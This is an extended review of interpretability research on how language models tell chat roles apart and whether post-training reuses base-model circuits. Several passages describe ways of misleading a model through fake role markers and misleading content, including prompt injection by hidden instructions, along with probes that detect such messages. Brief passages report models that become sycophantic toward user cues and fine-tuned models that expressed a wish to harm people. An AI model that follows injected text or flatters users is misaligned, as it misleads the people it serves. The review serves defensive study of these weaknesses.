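1. Pretraining lasted 500 steps. In 90% of the documents, the messages ran together without any markers. The rest had role words and markers made of ordinary tokens, like the labels in a plain transcript.
2. Instruction tuning lasted 200 steps. Every message now had special markers and a role word, and the loss counted only the assistant's content.
3. Adversarial training lasted 400 steps. In half of the documents, a user message had content from the tool distribution or the reverse, while the correct reply still depended on the true role.

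The researchers then tested whether the model's predictions were closer to the right reply distribution or the wrong one. In this table, "misled" means that most predictions were closer to the wrong one.

| Test conversation | After instruction tuning | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| All cues agree | Correct | Correct |
| Content suggests the wrong role | Misled | Correct |
| Ordinary-token markers suggest the wrong role | Correct | Misled |
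| Both suggest the wrong role | Misled | Misled |

The attention patterns changed in the same way. After instruction tuning, the final position attended almost entirely to nearby content tokens. After adversarial training, it attended to the latest role word at the start of a message, and it made little difference whether a special marker or an ordinary imitation came before that word. The plots average 64 training runs, though the researchers report that many individual runs look very similar.

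The accuracy tests support the obvious reading of these patterns, because the model made exactly the mistakes that each pattern would cause. Three-layer models had similar accuracy. In a full-sized model, however, a head that infers the role from content could be hard to recognise, because many other heads also attend to recent text.

### Why training stops short of the exact rule

The two-layer circuit that Edelman and colleagues built by hand to track roles exactly is one setting of a more general construction. In the general version, the first head also stores a content score. For each token $x$, let

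$$\ell(x)=\log\frac{D_u(x)}{D_t(x)}$$

where $D_u$ and $D_t$ are the probabilities of the token in user and tool messages. A token that is four times as common in user messages has $\ell=\log4\approx1.4$. The first head averages this value over nearby tokens to give $C_j$, and also records whether a real marker ($s_j^{\text{real}}$) or an imitation ($s_j^{\text{fake}}$) stands just before position $j$.

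The second head uses the attention score of the exact circuit with two added terms, for real opening markers and for imitations:

$$S_j=\kappa j+\gamma m_j+\beta\left(n_j+s_j^{\text{real}}+\eta\,s_j^{\text{fake}}\right)$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 at a real opening marker, and $n_j$ still picks out the words "user" and "tool". If $\alpha_j$ is the resulting attention weight, the head's output is

$$z=\sum_j\alpha_j\left[(1-w)\,C_j+w\,r_j\right]$$

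with $r_j$ equal to 1 for "user", −1 for "tool" and 0 for anything else. A positive $z$ means "user". With $w=0$, $\beta=0$ and a large $\gamma$, the circuit relies on content alone. With $w=1$, $\gamma=0$ and a large $\beta$, it reads the role word. It then accepts any marker if $\eta=1$ and only real ones if $\eta=0$.

The last two stages of training contain no imitation markers, so $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is always zero and $\eta$ has no effect on the loss. Adversarial training can therefore favour a larger $w$ but not a smaller $\eta$. Pretraining did contain markers written in ordinary tokens, and these were always accurate, so the trained model's reliance on imitations may date from that stage. Like the exact circuit, the general construction shows only what a small transformer could do, which may differ from what training produces.

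### Limited transfer in Qwen3.5-27B

The toy model suggests that training against misleading content doesn't protect a model from misleading layout. Edelman and colleagues checked this in Qwen3.5-27B by fine-tuning two versions on "Who Said What" questions, one with misleading content and the other with imitation markers. They then tested both on wordings, tasks and kinds of misleading text that neither version had trained on.

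| Accuracy | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on misleading layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

A model that had learned to use only the special tokens would score 100% in every row. Neither version did, even though each handled new examples of its own problem perfectly. The most likely explanation is that the model handles content and layout at least partly separately.

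The experiment confirms only half of the toy result. It shows poor transfer between the two problems, but it can't show a shift from one cue to the other. In the toy model, accuracy under misleading layout fell as the model stopped relying on content. Qwen3.5-27B already scored zero with misleading layout, so training on content couldn't lower its accuracy further.

### Why the self-index is compatible with this view

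These results seem at first to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding of a self-index, an internal mark on a model's own messages. Differences between models can't explain the conflict, because Li and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and so did Ye and colleagues.

The self-index study, however, used neutral descriptions, so style didn't compete with the role tag. Ye and colleagues' probes correctly classify unseen web passages, which shows that the tag leaves a trace in neutral text. In text with a strong conversational style, the tag still changes the scores, but style affects them more. A model can therefore mark its own messages and still process Ana's "How can I help you today?" much as it would process its own words.

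A self-index doesn't prevent this confusion. Both gpt-oss models have one, yet when Ye and colleagues put the models' replies inside tool tags, Assistantness stayed at 85% in the smaller model and 93% in the larger. Qwen3.5-27B has no self-index by Li and colleagues' test, and it failed both versions of "Who Said What". But this is weak evidence that the two are linked, because the index separates a model's own messages from external ones, while "Who Said What" is about tool messages.

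Replacing a few coordinates that depend on the role changed how several models answered questions about authorship, so the boundary between roles exists in the internal states (the latent space) of at least some models. The strongest statements of the style view, such as Ye and colleagues' claim that the boundary "does not exist in latent space", therefore go further than the evidence. A more cautious version is that style overrides the boundary when the two conflict.

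The two studies also measured different things. Ye and colleagues used probe scores to show that style dominates, while Li and colleagues used the models' answers to show the effect of the tag. Neither put assistant-like text in a user message and asked the model who had written it. With Ana's greeting, style would favour the answer "you" and the tag would favour "the user", and the existing results don't show which answer the model would give.

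### What a role probe can and can't show

If a linear probe can classify neutral text by role, the model's states contain information about the tag. When the same probe assigns a high CoTness to reasoning-style text inside user tags, the style has moved the states in a direction they would also move under a reasoning tag. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes tag and style as one signal, though they note that this holds only up to "overlapping linear projections".

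Because the effects of tags and style overlap, a probe can respond more strongly to style even when a later component responds only to the tag. Suppose a reasoning tag shifts a state by $(1,0)$ and reasoning style shifts it by $(2,3)$. A probe trained only on tags can use the weights $(1,0)$, which give 1 for the tag and 2 for the style, so style seems to have the larger effect. But a later component with the weights $(3,-2)$ would get 3 from the tag and $6-6=0$ from the style. To find out whether real models preserve this distinction, a researcher could train a probe on text in which tags and styles vary independently.

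Results also depend on how the probe is trained. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on whole conversations made of random tokens and tested the probes on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. In both models, the probes detected more than 99% of the messages that had misled the model, with no false alarms. The best of more than 100 probes based on Ye and colleagues' single-message design did clearly worse.

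*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) also adapted the single-message design to Qwen and Gemma models, and used the probability of "system" for detection. The probes scored between 0.63 and 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The adaptation was exploratory and concerned a different role, so it doesn't contradict the original results. But it means a weak signal may come from the probe rather than the model.

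Edelman and colleagues also study prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside material influence a model, as do Ye and colleagues. Ye and colleagues found that models followed such instructions more often when the probe gave the instructions a higher Userness score. The score therefore helps predict this behaviour, but the finding doesn't prove that later components use the direction the probe found, because the same wording could raise the score and change the behaviour by separate routes.

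In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show that, in a closely related task, success at predicting a model's behavior can differ greatly from success at controlling it. They trained probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the system or the user when the two gave conflicting instructions. The best probe was right 97% of the time. A classifier that knew only the type of conflict, the phrasing style and which side gave which instruction reached 80%, so much of the probe's accuracy can be matched without access to the model's states.

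Three standard ways of fitting a probe also produced very different directions, although all separated the outcomes well. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues added the direction that separated them best to the model's states, the share of coherent replies that followed the system rose only from 13% to 16%. Adding the average of four directions, each fitted to one kind of conflict, raised it to 53%. The researchers also trained accurate probes on gpt-oss-20b but didn't try to steer it.

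The corresponding test for role probes would be to change a message's states along the Userness direction and ask the model who wrote the message. Li and colleagues made this kind of edit for the self-index, and their results support a causal claim that the published role-probe scores alone can't support.

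## The view that post-training adjusts circuits the base model already has

The self-index and the reliance on style are both properties of finished chat models, so neither shows whether the parts behind them formed in pretraining or in post-training. One view is that post-training adds few new parts. On this view, the base model already has circuits it developed by learning to continue interviews, scripts and forum threads, and post-training changes when and how strongly it uses them.

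### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) state a general version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional figures and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. In their account, a user of a chat model mostly interacts with that character. They credit the idea to earlier writers, going back to 2022.

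They treat each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. In probability terms, if an example shows the reply $y$ to the prompt $x$, the weight of a character $c$ changes according to Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose a competent programmer character starts with a weight of 0.9 and a malicious one with 0.1, and the competent one leaves a security flaw in its code with probability 0.05 and the malicious one with probability 0.5. After one example of flawed code, multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.045 and 0.05, so the malicious character has the larger share. This would explain why models fine-tuned on insecure code have gone on to express a wish to harm people. It would also explain why the effect disappears when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, because a competent programmer would then write it too.

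As evidence from inside models, Marks and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version, though some features appear only after chat tuning. Features that respond to sarcasm or secrecy in human writing also make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive when researchers add them to the model's internal states.

The persona selection model concerns characters and their traits but doesn't specify which attention heads a chat model uses. A chat model could reuse everything the base model learned about characters and still build a new circuit to read the chat template. The persona selection model's proponents are also unsure how complete it is. Evidence about circuits has to come from comparing the same components before and after tuning.

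### Rewiring or gating

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, give the dispute a testable form. Tuning *rewires* a circuit if a largely new set of heads becomes critical, and *gates* it if the same heads remain critical but their influence changes. (Causal head gating, the search method, is a separate idea.)

They used prompts that state a false fact, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and then ask for the same fact again. The model can follow the prompt or its memory. A gradient score ranks each head by how much it shifts the balance between the two answers. If $A$ is the set of top heads in the base model and $B$ the set in the tuned model, their overlap is

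$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two lists of ten heads share eight, they contain 12 different heads in total, so $J=8/12$, or about 0.67. The researchers decided in advance to count an overlap above 0.6 as gating and one below 0.3 as rewiring. The overlap between connections could be used only to divide the gating cases into subtypes.

| Model family | Followed the false statement, base | Followed it, tuned | Overlap of heads | Overlap of connections |
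|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The head figures are averages over two lists, one of heads that favour the prompt and one of heads that favour memory. All three families count as gating, though Qwen only just passes. The result for connections depends on how many the comparison includes. All three families score 0.67 with the top ten, but none scores above 0.47 with the top thousand.

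The change in behaviour was also narrower than it appears in the table. When the same false fact appeared in a fluent passage with supporting details, the tuned models followed it 88% to 99% of the time, almost as often as the base models.

Ablation supports the claim that these heads matter both before and after tuning. Suppressing the five heads that most favour the prompt lowered the rate of following it by 31, 41 and 83 percentage points in the three base models, and by 10, 12 and 34 points in the tuned ones. The tuned models started from much lower rates, so the losses were closer as a share of the starting rate, at 46%, 64% and 95% before tuning and 38%, 55% and 92% after it. Suppressing random sets of five heads changed the rate by 3 points or less on average.

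The statistical test of the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Pandere and colleagues show that two random lists of heads would almost never agree so well, but we should expect some agreement because a tuned model starts from the base model's weights. A better benchmark would be the overlap between two lists from the same model with different prompts, which would show how much agreement is possible.

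### Heads that carry a user's opinion

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly until the user says "I believe the answer is (B)". To separate the attention heads that carry this opinion from those that retrieve an answer, they made a second version of each question that leaves out the opinion and instead swaps the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. The model's answer changes from D to B in both versions.

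Patching individual heads revealed two groups. Heads in layers 17 to 31 had an effect in both versions, so they probably retrieve whichever answer the model is going to give. A few heads before layer 17 had an effect only in the version with an opinion. When the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before, so these opinion heads don't just copy a letter.

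Chen and colleagues then compared the tuned model with its base model, head by head. A head's effect is the share of the gap between two runs that closes when that head is patched, like $R$ in the example with Ana and Ben.

| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between effects in the two models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
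| Slope of tuned effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest heads, base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest heads, tuned model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

Retrieval hardly changed between the base and tuned models. Most of the strongest opinion heads already had an effect in the base model, and that effect more than doubled in the tuned model. This change is close to the definition of gating, and it occurs in the heads that carry the user's opinion.

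The size of the increase is less certain. The early average covers the ten heads that score highest in the tuned model, and selecting them this way makes them look weaker in the base model. The slope of 1.33 uses all the early heads and suggests a smaller increase. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

A second problem is that the base model, which has no chat template, received plain text, while the tuned model received the same words in a user message. Part of the increase may therefore come from the template. The template attributes a statement such as "The answer is (B)" to the user, whereas plain text doesn't attribute it to anyone. If a tuned model gives more weight to statements by users, the early heads would have a larger effect even if their own weights had not changed.

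### Two hundred examples without a misleading cue

Gupta and colleagues' work on misleading cues shows how much format can distort such comparisons. A model "caves" if it answers a question correctly on its own but switches to a wrong answer when a cue suggests it. The team tested six base models and their tuned versions in both formats, using only questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue.

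| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned | Chat format, base | Chat format, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

In chat format, tuning seems to create caving in four of the six models, but the base versions of those four answered at most 16% of the questions correctly in that format even without a cue, so they had few right answers to abandon. In plain text, the increase remains only in OLMo-2-7B, and it is no longer significant when the researchers score the text the model writes instead of its letter probabilities. Most base models already follow cues, so the open question is why they start to do so in chat format.

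Very little fine-tuning is enough to make a base model choose the answer a user suggests. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model for 50 steps on 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. They then tested it in chat format on questions where Meta's own tuned model had followed the cue. The share of cued questions on which it chose the suggested option rose from about 0.2 to between 0.86 and 0.94 in three runs with different examples. The Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint, trained from the same base model on 939,000 examples, scored 0.80.

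The new behaviour also used some of the same heads as Meta's tuned model. Patching the eight strongest heads from that model reversed 54% to 73% of the switched answers, compared with 3% or less for random heads. Tuning on even 200 programming examples raised the share to between 0.81 and 0.91, though patching the same eight heads then reversed only 37% to 58% of the switches. The briefly tuned models were weaker assistants than the Tulu checkpoint, answering about half of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 73%.

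Fifty steps seem too few to build a circuit that happens to use the same heads as another company's model, but they did change the weights. A prompt can't change the weights, so the effect of context is better evidence. When Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, the base model's rate rose from 0.22 to 0.69 without further training. Patching six of the circuit's heads undid 53% of the switches the turns had caused.

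### The control for chat roles

The eight turns contain both role markers and examples of helpful answers. To separate the two, the researchers wrote the same eight texts as pairs labelled "Q:" and "A:" and put them all inside the first user message. They ran this version on 383 test items, each pairing one of 100 questions with one of four types of cue. They had chosen the items without looking at any model's answers.

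| Input to the base model | Correct without a cue | Rise in probability of the suggested option | Correct answers that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 48% | 0.31 | 77% of 183 |
| Chat format, nothing before the question | 3% | 0.06 | 0% of 11 |
| Chat format, eight turns with roles | 25% | 0.14 | 46% of 97 |
| Chat format, same text without roles | 14% | 0.04 | 0% of 53 |

The model answered 41 items, from 11 questions, correctly after both kinds of text. On those items, it switched 19 times after the turns with roles and never after the text without them. The role markers clearly made a difference, but they may not be enough on their own, because the turns with roles also taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions in this format, as the rise in accuracy shows.

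The researchers tried to settle this with turns that had the same markers but different content, in which a user stated a wrong fact and the assistant agreed with it or corrected it. The control is inconclusive because the base model almost never gave either the right answer or the suggested one, which left no caving to measure. Without a cue, it was right in only 3% to 5% of cases. After these turns, it chose the suggested option in 1% of cases or fewer, but with so few right answers to begin with, that low rate doesn't show that markers alone have no effect.

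The first row of the table matters more for the dispute because it shows that the base model followed cues most strongly in plain text, with no chat roles. Roles are therefore not part of the mechanism that follows a cue. They matter in chat format because the base model needs some help to use that mechanism there.

### One head or a changing set

If tuning only strengthens the base model's heads, we should be able to choose a head in the base model and see its activity increase. Gupta and colleagues compared heads across 15 checkpoints of five models. At each checkpoint, they chose the head that attended most to the cue within a fixed band of layers, and recorded how often its attention went to the suggested letter. This rate had a correlation of 0.96 with caving. But when they chose the head once, in the base model, and followed it into the tuned checkpoints, the correlation was −0.47.

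Taken at face value, the two figures mean that some head always attends to the cue when the model caves, but not always the same head, which would count against the simplest form of gating. But the evidence is thin. The 0.96 mostly reflects the gap between base and post-trained models. Among the ten post-trained checkpoints alone, the correlation is 0.58, which isn't significant. The −0.47 comes from ten checkpoints, and a correlation of that size would arise by chance about one time in six. The attention rate also partly reflects the option the model is about to choose. The researchers base none of their main claims on these correlations. None of the checkpoints comes from the middle of pretraining, so they can't show when the heads formed.

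### Where tuning makes the change

Copying weights from one model into another tests this more directly. If tuning had built cue-following into the circuit's heads, restoring the base model's weights should remove it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for six of these heads into the Tulu SFT checkpoint. The checkpoint then chose the suggested option at a rate of 0.81 to 0.82, compared with 0.80 before. The change in behaviour evidently doesn't come from those weights.

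Copying tuned weights into the base model suggests that the change lies in earlier layers than the circuit's heads. When the base model received the tuned weights of the MLPs in its first two layers, the rate in chat format rose from 0.21 to 0.57. With all of the first 12 layers, it reached 0.90, and accuracy without a cue rose from 3% to 72%. The circuit's heads are in layers 15 to 20, so they kept their original weights in these tests. They began to follow cues because their input changed.

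A single direction can replace much of that input. The researchers averaged the residual stream at the last token in layer 12 over many prompts without cues, subtracted the base model's average from the tuned model's, and added the difference to the base model. The altered base model chose the suggested option in 87% of cases, compared with 78% for the tuned model and 18% when a random direction was added instead. The match is partial, because without a cue the altered base model answered just 40% of questions correctly, compared with 79% for the tuned model.

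Later stages of post-training also seem to act in layers before the heads that attend to the cue. In 12 of 13 comparisons, cues had a larger effect after the final reinforcement-learning stage than after DPO. To find the cause, the researchers replaced each checkpoint's attention patterns in the six layers just below those heads with the patterns the other checkpoint produced on the same prompt. They then measured the share of the difference in the cue's effect that the swap transferred, which is similar to $R$ in activation patching.

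Swapping the chosen layers transferred 0.72 and 0.73 of the difference in Tulu-3-8B and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2-7B, for swaps in the two directions. The differences themselves are small, at about 0.07 on one set of questions. In Tulu, some of the first random control sets did as well as the chosen layers. The researchers then noticed that those sets included layer 17, which contains one of the circuit's main heads. They drew 20 new sets for each model that excluded the circuit's layers, and none transferred as much as 0.3 of the difference.

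Changing the attention of the cue-reading heads had no such effect in Tulu and a weaker one in OLMo. The heads that Gupta and colleagues identified stay much as they were, and tuning changes what earlier layers send to them, so "post-training adjusts existing circuits" describes these results only loosely. The copies and swaps don't show whether the earlier layers do this with parts the base model already had or with new ones.

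### The Assistant Axis

The persona selection model predicts that the Assistant itself, and not only the circuits it uses, has a forerunner in the base model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the residual stream. They gave three chat models system prompts for 275 roles, such as editor, ghost and consultant, and asked each role the same 240 questions. With five system prompts per role, this made 1,200 responses for each. Another model judged whether each response really played the role. For each role $r$, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the suitable responses to get a vector $\bar h_r$. They also computed $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ from responses in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference

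$$a=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

where the sum covers only the $R$ roles that the model played fully. The axis points in nearly the same direction as the one along which the roles differ most, with consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. Moving a chat model's states away from the Assistant end made it more willing to claim a human name or a birthplace.

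Lu and colleagues took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the states of the base models. Base models can't reliably answer questions about themselves, so the researchers gave them openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 continuations at each strength. With the axis added, the speakers in these texts were more often therapists and consultants and less often people with a religious purpose, and more of them called themselves friendly or helpful. The direction thus already represents a helpful person before post-training, and the researchers suggest that associations such as being an AI come later.

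They also ran Gemma's base model on the tuned model's responses and found nearly the same main directions of difference between roles. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models processed the same text, and a ghost's monologue differs from a consultant's report in vocabulary and style. Two models that represent style similarly would produce similar directions even if the directions influenced the behavior of only one.

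There may not be a single Assistant Axis to inherit, since the axis differs across languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B, using translated prompts and a smaller set of roles and questions. They compared each axis with the English one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The values ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and were higher for languages with more text on the web.

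Measurement noise explains little of the difference between the English and Swahili axes. Two independent English axes had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili ones 0.886. Dividing the English-Swahili similarity of 0.378 by $\sqrt{0.969\times0.886}$, the standard correction for noise, raises it only to about 0.41. An axis calculated in English is therefore not a universal measure of how Assistant-like a model is.

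The result complicates the idea of a single axis, but it doesn't count against the idea that models inherit it. Yoo and colleagues studied only tuned models. An axis that comes from pretraining should vary with the characters in each language's texts, while one that comes from post-training should vary with the number of example conversations in each language. Either explanation would fit the observed pattern, and the researchers can't tell them apart without the training data.

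### Whether role tracking is inherited too

All these studies find something in the tuned model that has a counterpart in the base model. They don't show whether the parts that track who is speaking are also inherited, because the circuits they examine deal with cues, opinions, false facts and personas, and their comparisons leave out the speaker's role or hold it constant.

Pandere and colleagues used no chat template and gave the base and tuned models the same tokens. Their prompts contain no user or assistant, so a circuit for telling the two apart would have had no roles to distinguish. For the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues averaged only responses from the assistant's turn, whether the speaker was a ghost or the default Assistant. Both averages therefore include whatever the role tag adds to the states, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

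For the comparison with the base model in the opinion study, Chen and colleagues deliberately replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)". They did this because they think the convention by which "I" means the user and "you" means the model is a product of post-training, though they don't test this claim. If they are right, post-training adjusts opinion heads that the base model already has, but creates the link from "I" to the user.

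They also found a response to pushback that depends more on the conversation. When the user asks only "Are you sure?", they give no opinion, so the model has to return to its own earlier answer. Only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion, and several of the others seemed to suppress the original answer. The comparison with the base model didn't include these heads, so their origin is unknown.

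Gupta and colleagues used chat roles, but the heads they studied seem largely insensitive to who gives the hint. Their results are compatible with two explanations of how role tracking develops. In one, the base model already tracks speakers in transcripts, and a little tuning connects that ability to the chat template's markers. In the other, post-training builds a new part in the early layers that detects the template and activates heads inherited from the base model. Either would explain why the first 12 layers matter so much and why 200 examples are enough.

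The exchange between Ana and Ben could help separate these histories. In the version with swapped role labels, a model must use the labels to answer "What is my name?" correctly. A researcher could run this version as a plain transcript on the Llama-3.1-8B base model, look for heads that carry the label to the name, and then patch the same heads in the Tulu checkpoint, both on the transcript and in the chat template. If the heads matter in the base model and in both Tulu tests, the tuned model is using an inherited circuit. If they matter only for transcripts, and other heads matter in the template, tuning has added a separate circuit.

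Copying base weights into the tuned model would then show where any new route lies. If the tuned model still finds the right name with base weights in its label-reading heads, the change is probably in the layers that feed those heads, as it was for cues. If it starts to confuse Ana with Ben but can still copy names in ordinary sentences, tuning has changed the heads that read the speaker's role.

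## The view that post-training builds new parts

A comparison that starts from the base model's circuits can show what happened to them, but it can't find parts that the base model lacked. Much of the evidence for reuse comes from such comparisons. Pandere and colleagues and Chen and colleagues studied tasks that base models can already do. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the 189 heads behind in-context learning in the Qwen3-4B base model still account for most of that ability in the instruct version, though their strength has changed. Gupta and colleagues list several other studies that report reused or strengthened circuits. These results don't rule out new parts that do something a base model rarely has to do, such as reading a chat template.

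Qwen3.8-27B has a self-index, but two predecessors with the same architecture do not. Li and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to training, which is a hint that post-training builds new parts. A more direct test would search the base and chat models together, without starting from a list of old parts.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They ran both models on the same mixture of web and chat text and recorded the residual stream at layer 13, the middle of the network. The strength of feature $j$ depends on both states:

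$$f_j=\text{ReLU}\left(a_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}+a_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}+b_j\right)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's state from the same strengths but with separate vectors:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+c^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+c^{\text{chat}}$$

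Training makes the rebuilt states as accurate as possible while keeping few features active, about 100 at a time in this study.

If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's states, its base vector is useless and should shrink to nothing. The relative length of the two vectors therefore seems to identify what is new:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

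With a chat vector of length 2 and a base vector of length 0.2, $\Delta_j$ is 0.95. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" if its $\Delta_j$ is 0.9 or more and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Earlier researchers had suggested that chat-only features were concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

### How an old feature comes to look new

The original crosscoder keeps the number of active features low with an L1 penalty, which it adds to the reconstruction error:

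$$\mu\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

The constant $\mu$ sets the size of the penalty for using a feature. Minder and colleagues show two ways this penalty can make a feature look chat-only when the base model has it too.

*Complete shrinkage* can happen when both models use a feature but the base model uses it more weakly. Keeping a short base vector would make the rebuilt base state slightly more accurate but also add to the penalty. If the penalty outweighs the gain, training shrinks the vector to zero, and the base model's share of the feature ends up in the reconstruction error.

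In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one shared feature in two. Suppose both models represent that a question has just ended, with vectors of length 1, and the feature has strength $\alpha$. The penalty for a single shared feature is $\alpha(1+1)=2\alpha$. The crosscoder could instead use one feature with only a base vector and another with only a chat vector, both at strength $\alpha$. The total penalty is then $\alpha(1+0)+\alpha(0+1)=2\alpha$, and the two features rebuild both states just as well. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared version, and the split version contains a feature with $\Delta=1$.

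To detect these errors, the researchers take a chat-only feature's chat vector and ask how much of it the base model's states contain. They call this latent scaling. It finds the multiplier $\beta$ for which $\beta f_j d_j^{\text{chat}}$ comes closest to the model's states over many texts, which has the usual least-squares solution:

$$\beta_j=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h(x_i)}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2\,\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}$$

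They calculate $\beta$ for both models and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To identify which error occurred, they repeat the calculation on the two parts of the state. A high ratio in the reconstruction error points to shrinkage, while a high ratio in the rebuilt state points to decoupling. A feature passes if its ratio is below 0.2 in the reconstruction error and below 0.5 in the rebuilt state.

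The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed. To fix this, the team limited the features with a different method, called BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ texts, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ and sets the rest to zero. Nothing penalises the length of a vector, so there is less pressure to shrink a weak one. The method also discourages splitting a feature, because the two halves take up two of the $nk$ places and the shared version takes up one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed. Later work has adopted BatchTopK, including *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models from different developers.

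### The features that survive

Many of the remaining features respond to recognisable situations in a chat. Some are active on requests that the model should refuse, and different kinds of request activate different features. Others respond when a user states something false or leaves out necessary information.

One feature comes close to detecting that a remark is addressed to the model. It responds to questions about personal experiences and feelings, and reached a strength of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" However, the two questions differ in tense as well as in the person they ask about. A better test would put "When were you scared?" in a story, with one character asking another. If the feature were just as strong there, it would be responding to personal questions in general, whoever they were addressed to.

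To test whether such features affect the output, Minder and colleagues added the features' chat vectors to the base model's states and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the remaining gap between the resulting next-token predictions and the chat model's. They ranked the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Near the start of the reply, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features that most affected the predictions.

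About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the markers and role words that separate the messages. The researchers therefore tried another replacement, taking the chat model's state at template tokens and the base model's state everywhere else. This worked as well as adding the top half of the features at every token, or slightly better. Much of what tuning changed evidently appears at template tokens, where a part that reads the speaker's role would have to work.

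This is the best evidence for the view that post-training builds new parts, but it could be explained another way. Little in pretraining would have taught Gemma's base model what the template's special tokens mean. The two models would therefore differ at those positions even if tuning had only connected the tokens to existing circuits.

Minder and colleagues also say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new places. If both models have a direction for some concept but the chat model also uses it on other texts, the dictionary of their ideal crosscoder contains that direction twice, as a shared feature and as a chat-only one. Latent scaling doesn't remove the ambiguity, because texts on which a feature has zero strength drop out of the sums for $\beta$. For example, if the base model marks the end of a question in a plain transcript and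 the chat model makes the same mark at a closing token, the second use could pass every test and count as chat-specific.

The corrected method may also miss new features. It fills its budget with the features that most reduce the two models' combined error, so it picks a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only one that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. When the team gave each model its own budget, they got more chat-only features, but decoupling increased and no more of them passed the tests. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) looked for the effects of narrow fine-tuning in ten models altered in known ways. BatchTopK crosscoders found the relevant feature in four or five of them, depending on the budget, and a method designed for this task found it in all ten.

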